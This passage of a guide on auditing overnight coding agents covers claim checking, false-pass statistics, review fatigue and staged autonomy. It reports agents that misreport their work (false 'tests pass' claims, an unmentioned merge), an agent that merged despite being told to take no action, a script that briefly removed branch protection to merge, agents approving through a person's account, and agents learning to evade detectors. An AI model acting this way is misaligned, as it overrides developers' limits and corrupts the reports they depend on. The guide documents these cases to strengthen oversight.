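| False claims caught (recall) | 86.98% (421 of 484) | 59.71% (289 of 484) |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% (421 of 463) | 78.75% (289 of 367) |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, but the user had to press a "Load more" button to see more entries. FaithDetector flagged the claim, and the plain prompt missed it.

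One of FaithDetector's 42 false alarms concerned `package-lock.json`, a file that the `npm install` command normally creates. The agent reported that the command had generated the file. The records showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded, and the human annotators accepted this as enough evidence. FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A developer can deal with one such alarm in a few seconds, but would soon tire of a detector that required separate confirmation of every routine step.

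About a fifth of the claims in this test were false. If only 5% were false and the detector made errors at the same rates, about a third of its alarms would be wrong. The detector also missed 63 false claims, so a report without alarms can still contain false claims.

FaithDetector checks the claims a report makes, so it can miss misleading omissions. The prompt should require the agent to state how many files it read, so that the detector has a claim to check. The researchers also warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

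Agents can make the comparison easier by attaching evidence to each claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires every claim to name a source that a program can retrieve. The program rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. It compares exact values directly and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited text. A nightly report could follow the same rule by citing a commit and a log entry for each claim.

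*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that helps a person trace a claim back to its evidence. The tool records a Codex session and groups each command with its result. A model then connects these groups in a graph, using links labelled "produces", "checked by" or "supports", among others. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links to the changed files, the tests and the original records.

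In the coding example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, that finds a short route through a series of points in a fixed order. The first tests covered the order of the points. Only after they had passed did the agent look at how the library handles missing points, add a safeguard and write a test for it. The final report mentioned a single successful test run, while the graph showed which behavior each test had covered.

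LEDGER's recorded events come directly from the session, but the model chooses the groups and links and can get them wrong. Kim and colleagues present two examples and no measure of accuracy, so LEDGER is better suited to finding evidence than to deciding whether a claim is true.

### One report, five claims

Suppose the date library run leaves this report:

```
1. I converted delivery_dates.py, returns.py and gift_cards.py.
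2. The full test suite passes: 412 tests, none skipped.
3. I did not change any tests.
4. The checkout page shows the correct delivery date.
5. All of this work is in pull request 87.
```

The developer starts with claim 5, because the pull request determines which version of the code the other checks should use.

| Claim | What the developer finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5. Pull request | The latest code commit in the log is `d07e5b2`. Pull request 87 contains it and targets the main branch. | Supported |
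| 1. Three files converted | All three files have changed. A text search finds no use of the old library in the first two, but `gift_cards.py` still calls it once. | False for one file |
| 2. Tests pass | The log shows 412 passes at 02:51. At 02:58, the agent tidied `returns.py` and committed it without testing again. A rerun on `d07e5b2` gives 411 passes and one failure. | True at 02:51, false for the delivered code |
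| 3. Tests unchanged | The list of changes to the tests, their settings and the CI configuration is empty. | Supported |
| 4. Checkout page | The log shows a test with a mock delivery service. The agent never opened the page. | Unsupported |

The rerun alone would not have exposed the problem in `gift_cards.py`. The old library is still installed, so the remaining call works and no test fails because of it.

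The developer undoes the 02:58 edit and reruns the full check. All 412 tests pass, and the search still finds the old library only in `gift_cards.py`. The developer then opens the checkout page in a test copy and places two orders, one at midday and one just before midnight, when a time zone error is most likely to show. Both delivery dates are correct. Claim 4 was right for the two cases tried, although the agent had no evidence for it.

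The script marks `delivery_dates.py` and `returns.py` as passed. It leaves `gift_cards.py` marked as attempted and records the line that still calls the old library as the error, so the next run can start there.

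## How much to review and when to allow more autonomy

Checking five claims that closely could take most of an hour, and a nightly run produces a new report every morning, so the developer has to choose which items to examine. Later, the developer also has to decide whether the agent may merge some changes on its own. Both decisions depend on how often a recorded pass is false and how much damage a false pass does.

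### What an error rate means for ten items

Suppose a run marks ten items as passed, and each pass has a probability of 0.85 of being right. The 0.85 is an assumption for this example. If the errors are also independent, so that one false pass makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all ten are right is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

On four nights out of five, the state file would contain at least one false pass.

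Now assume that a checker catches 87% of false passes and wrongly flags 2.2% of true ones. FaithDetector scored about that well on single claims, though it might do worse on whole items. Out of 10,000 passed items, the checker would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 false passes | 1,305 | 195 |
| 8,500 true passes | 187 | 8,313 |

Bayes' rule gives the share of false passes among the items without a flag:

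(0.15 × 0.13) / (0.15 × 0.13 + 0.85 × 0.978) ≈ 0.023

The checker has cut the share of false passes from 15% to about 2.3%, so ten unflagged items are all correct about 79% of the time (0.977¹⁰). The developer has to look at the one or two items in ten that the checker flags, and about seven in eight of those flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on the starting rate of false passes. If that rate were 30%, the same checker would leave 5.4% false, and all ten would be right only 57% of the time. A developer therefore needs to estimate the rate by sampling their own runs.

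### When errors share a cause

Errors in the same run often aren't independent. In Holloran's *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (2026), two agents reorganized CI settings on the same day. Each reported that the tests passed, but both pull requests failed in CI within minutes because the changes broke tests that look for particular job names. In another run, two of seven pull requests failed the same duplicate-code check, which CI runs but the agents' test command leaves out.

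In the next table, the average stays at 1.5 false passes in ten, and only how they cluster changes. In the middle row, one night in ten has a fault that makes every pass false, such as an outdated test command. On the other nights, each pass has an independent 5.6% chance of being false.

| Assumption | All ten right | All ten wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 20% | About 6 in a billion |
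| A shared fault one night in ten | 51% | 10% |
| Every error shared | 85% | 15% |

A developer who assumes that false passes are independent will underestimate how often a night's work has none and will think a night with many is practically impossible. Faults shared across items are easy to find, since checking any one affected item can reveal them. After finding a false pass, the developer should look for the same cause in the other items before going on.

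The checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. If a third of the false passes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares and never catches, about 7% of the unflagged items are false instead of 2.3%.

Holloran's agents now have to run exactly the commands that CI runs and paste the test program's summary line, such as "3933 passed", into their reports. Holloran can compare that line with the CI log in five seconds.

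### The morning routine

The quick checks come first, because a failure there can make the slower ones pointless.

1. **Confirm that the run happened.** The report should carry last night's date and the latest commit, and the launcher's log should show a start and an end. A status of "Succeeded" is not enough.
2. **Compare the state file with the version history.** Every new pass should name a commit that exists, and every new commit should belong to an item. Look for merges too, including any the report doesn't mention.
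3. **Read the blocked items.** A two-minute answer can free an item for the next run. Open the file that each item cites, because the obstacle may not exist.
4. **Look at changes to the tests, their settings and the CI configuration.** An unexpected change here casts doubt on every pass from that night.
5. **Review the risky changes in full.**
6. **Sample the rest.**

A case in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows why the second step matters. Manji leads engineering at a London fintech startup and runs many Claude Code sessions in parallel. In August 2026, an agent that had been told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't reveal the merges, and the team learned of them from a routine query of the repository.

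For the fifth step, reading the changed lines may not be enough. Both engineers at the startup told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a new test that had passed in CI, and it failed three times out of five. The same engineer approved two other pull requests "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the precondition being met. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve once the condition is met.

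### Choosing how deeply to review

Reviewing an item is worth the time, on average, when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that the pass is false, *d* is the chance that the review finds the error, *L* is the cost of letting the error through, and *R* is the cost of the review. Assume that a review takes 10 minutes and finds 70% of errors. With no checker and *p* at 15%, the review pays if an error would cost more than about 95 minutes. For an unflagged item with *p* at 2.3%, the error would have to cost more than ten hours.

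The harm from an error includes the work of undoing it as well as the damage it does before anyone notices. A badly worded log message takes a few minutes to fix. Wrong dates on invoices that customers have already received could easily take more than ten hours to sort out, even if one command removes the faulty code.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap error** | Sample. Example: the wording of a log message | Read the change. Example: the name of a function that other companies' programs will call |
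| **Costly error** | Read it and try the product. Example: the delivery date at checkout | Test it on a copy of the real data, and run the final step with a person present. Example: converting saved invoice dates |

### Auditing a sample

Judging risk in advance won't catch everything. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. At merge, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others. The clearest sign was the number of commits, so pull requests with many commits are good candidates for full review. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the rest.

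A script should draw the sample after the run ends, so the agent can't know which items a reviewer will check. The reviewer then checks each sampled item in full, which includes running the hidden tests and trying the product if there is one. A quick glance would miss many false passes and make the false-pass rate look too low.

Suppose the developer checks 30 items this way and finds no false passes. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

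(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

which is about 9.5%. Nearly one pass in ten could be false, and a clean sample of 30 would still turn up one time in twenty. Larger samples narrow this down slowly:

| Items checked, none false | Highest plausible rate of false passes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single false pass among 30 items raises the limit to about 15%. At three sampled items a night, checking 30 items takes ten nights and checking 130 takes more than six weeks.

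These limits apply to a continuing stream of similar items. If a job has only 40 files and checks on 30 of them find no errors, ten files remain unchecked, and at 95% confidence at most two of those are wrong. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so 30 items from one night are weaker evidence than 30 spread over ten nights.

### Five months of scheduled runs

Holloran's *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026) describes a routine of this kind in daily use, though a post from two days earlier lists nine repositories. Five times a day, a Claude Code session collects tasks and hands each one to a subagent with a fresh copy of the code. Before a subagent may open a pull request, a separate model that is given only the changes has to reply "No issues found", which can take several rounds.

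Nothing merges without Holloran. The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. Holloran is asked to review a pull request only after every CI check has passed. Decisions that only Holloran can make go into a file of numbered questions, so an agent in a later run can report which question is blocking it. Each pull request also lists the findings the subagent skipped and why, and Holloran reads that list first.

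One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. The system has written 98 notes about things that went wrong, including some corrections to earlier notes.

Most of the problems were in the infrastructure around the model. Agents reported passing tests because they had run the wrong checks or because their machine had a different version of the runtime. Logins failed without triggering an alarm, and agents working at the same time interfered with one another. After Holloran made some repositories private, a month's allowance of CI time ran out in 11 days. Access tokens leaked into transcripts. One pull request passed its checks at 03:13 and failed them at 03:20 without any new commit, because in between someone had published a security warning about a dependency. The system now repeats the checks just before it asks for a review.

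The account shows that one person can keep such a system going for five months and that these faults occur. It can't show how often they occur elsewhere or whether the system saves time overall, since there is nothing to compare it with. The 33 merges out of 36 aren't a success rate, because the post doesn't report how many needed fixing later, and Holloran had about five and a half minutes for each pull request if "a few hours" means three. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that being merged is not a reliable sign of good code.

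### Should a person approve every merge?

Holloran's rule is common among developers who run agents overnight. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts issues, plans and builds on its own but leaves merging to a person. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the merged code and engineers are responsible for final approval.

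The main argument for the rule is that it gives a person the chance to catch an agent's mistakes before they reach users, and makes someone responsible for the result. Agents' merged changes need later fixes more often than people's do, and automated reviewers aren't yet an obvious substitute for human ones. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), pull requests reviewed only by an AI tool were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for those reviewed only by people. Among 98 of the AI-reviewed pull requests that were closed without being merged, 60.2% had received comments that were mostly noise. However, people may leave the less promising pull requests to the tool, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

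The rule is also easy to enforce with a server permission. Grazier (2026) reports in *Only the Human Merges* that an agent merged a change on September 24 despite the line "an agent never merges" in an instruction file. Four days later, Grazier enforced the rule through a permission on the server, and no agent had merged a change since.

The first argument against the rule is that review capacity is limited. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of approvals without comment per reviewer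 roughly doubled.

The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise. That could mean the lost reviews had been catching few problems, but He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

Using AI for code review doesn't seem to remove the bottleneck. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before for 47%, and less often for 19%. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to use it.

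Approval can also become routine. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, and comments on the code fell by 22% over the same span. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in each reviewer's earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like fading attention than a response to better agents. Still, the agents may have improved during those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

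People do even worse when they approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic figures reported by Hightower (2026), people approved 97% of permission prompts and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's classifier caught 89%. This gap may not carry over to merges, which come up less often and give reviewers more time to think, and the figures come from the company that sells the classifier. In *Automating Myself Out of Development*, Isabekyan (2026) reports being able to follow only two or three features at once before the approvals became mindless.

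A recorded approval may not involve a person at all. At Manji's startup, 263 merges into the main branch had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but no record shows which. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people.

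Some companies no longer require a person to review low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which scores the risk of each change, has a language model review it, and merges those that pass every check. It has merged 331,720 changes without waiting for a person's review. Developers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures mostly show that RADAR picks safe changes, since the risky ones go to people. GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests too, as Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*.

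For one developer with a nightly job, approving every merge is still the better rule. One person can handle ten items a night, and each approval takes seconds. The developer can merge an unflagged, low-risk item without reading it, as long as nobody later counts that approval as a review. A company with thousands of changes a day can't approve every merge this way, and a narrow exemption from approval, with good records, is probably safer there than approvals nobody has time to think about.

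### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Meta grants exemptions from review to one kind of automated job at a time. To qualify, Adams and colleagues require a job to have 60 days without a production incident, few reverts, few rejections by people, and a minimum number of merged changes. Each exempt job has a daily cap, and its changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can stop them. Meta permanently blocks some jobs that have caused incidents. It also excludes any job with a word such as "test" in its name, so that such jobs can't alter the test system unsupervised.

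A single developer can use a smaller version:

| Level | What the agent may do | What it takes to move up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Report, without changing anything | Three clean trial runs |
| 2 | Open pull requests, all of which the developer reads | 30 items in a row without a false pass |
| 3 | Open pull requests, of which the developer reads the risky ones and a sample | 59 sampled items without a false pass, and 60 days without an incident |
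| 4 | Merge one kind of low-risk change after a delay, up to a daily cap | Sampling continues |

The counts come from the sampling table, and the 60-day figure comes from Meta. Both are starting points that nobody has tested for nightly runs. At three items a night, the date library job would end long before it reached level 4, so a short job may never justify the effort.

The agent must not be able to change the rules it works under. At Manji's startup, agents had credentials that let them turn off branch protection. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Only the developer's own account should be able to change those settings, and that account should not be logged in on the agent's machine.

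Teams should withdraw autonomy faster than they grant it. If an agent merges without permission, alters a protected test or gets around an access limit, every job with the same credentials goes back to level 1 that morning. After an incident, the team pauses the kind of change that caused it.

For ordinary errors, two false passes in a batch of 30 sampled items can move the job down one level. If the true rate has risen to 15%, this rule detects it about 95% of the time. If the rate is still 2.3%, the rule demotes the job needlessly about 15% of the time, which only adds some reading.

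The developer's attention also needs checking. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and examining long runs of approvals. A developer who works alone can't rotate reviewers, but a script can occasionally put a known fault into a pull request on a test copy of the repository. If the developer approves it, they are catching fewer faults in review than it seems.

A new model makes the old record much less useful, because a different model produced the 59 clean items. After repeating the three trial runs, the developer should move the job down to level 2 and restart the count, even if the new model scores better on benchmarks. A major change to the prompt, the harness, the permissions or the checker also resets the count. Cloud services can switch models without any action by the developer, so the launcher should record the model's name and version for every run, and a change in either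 should lower the level automatically.
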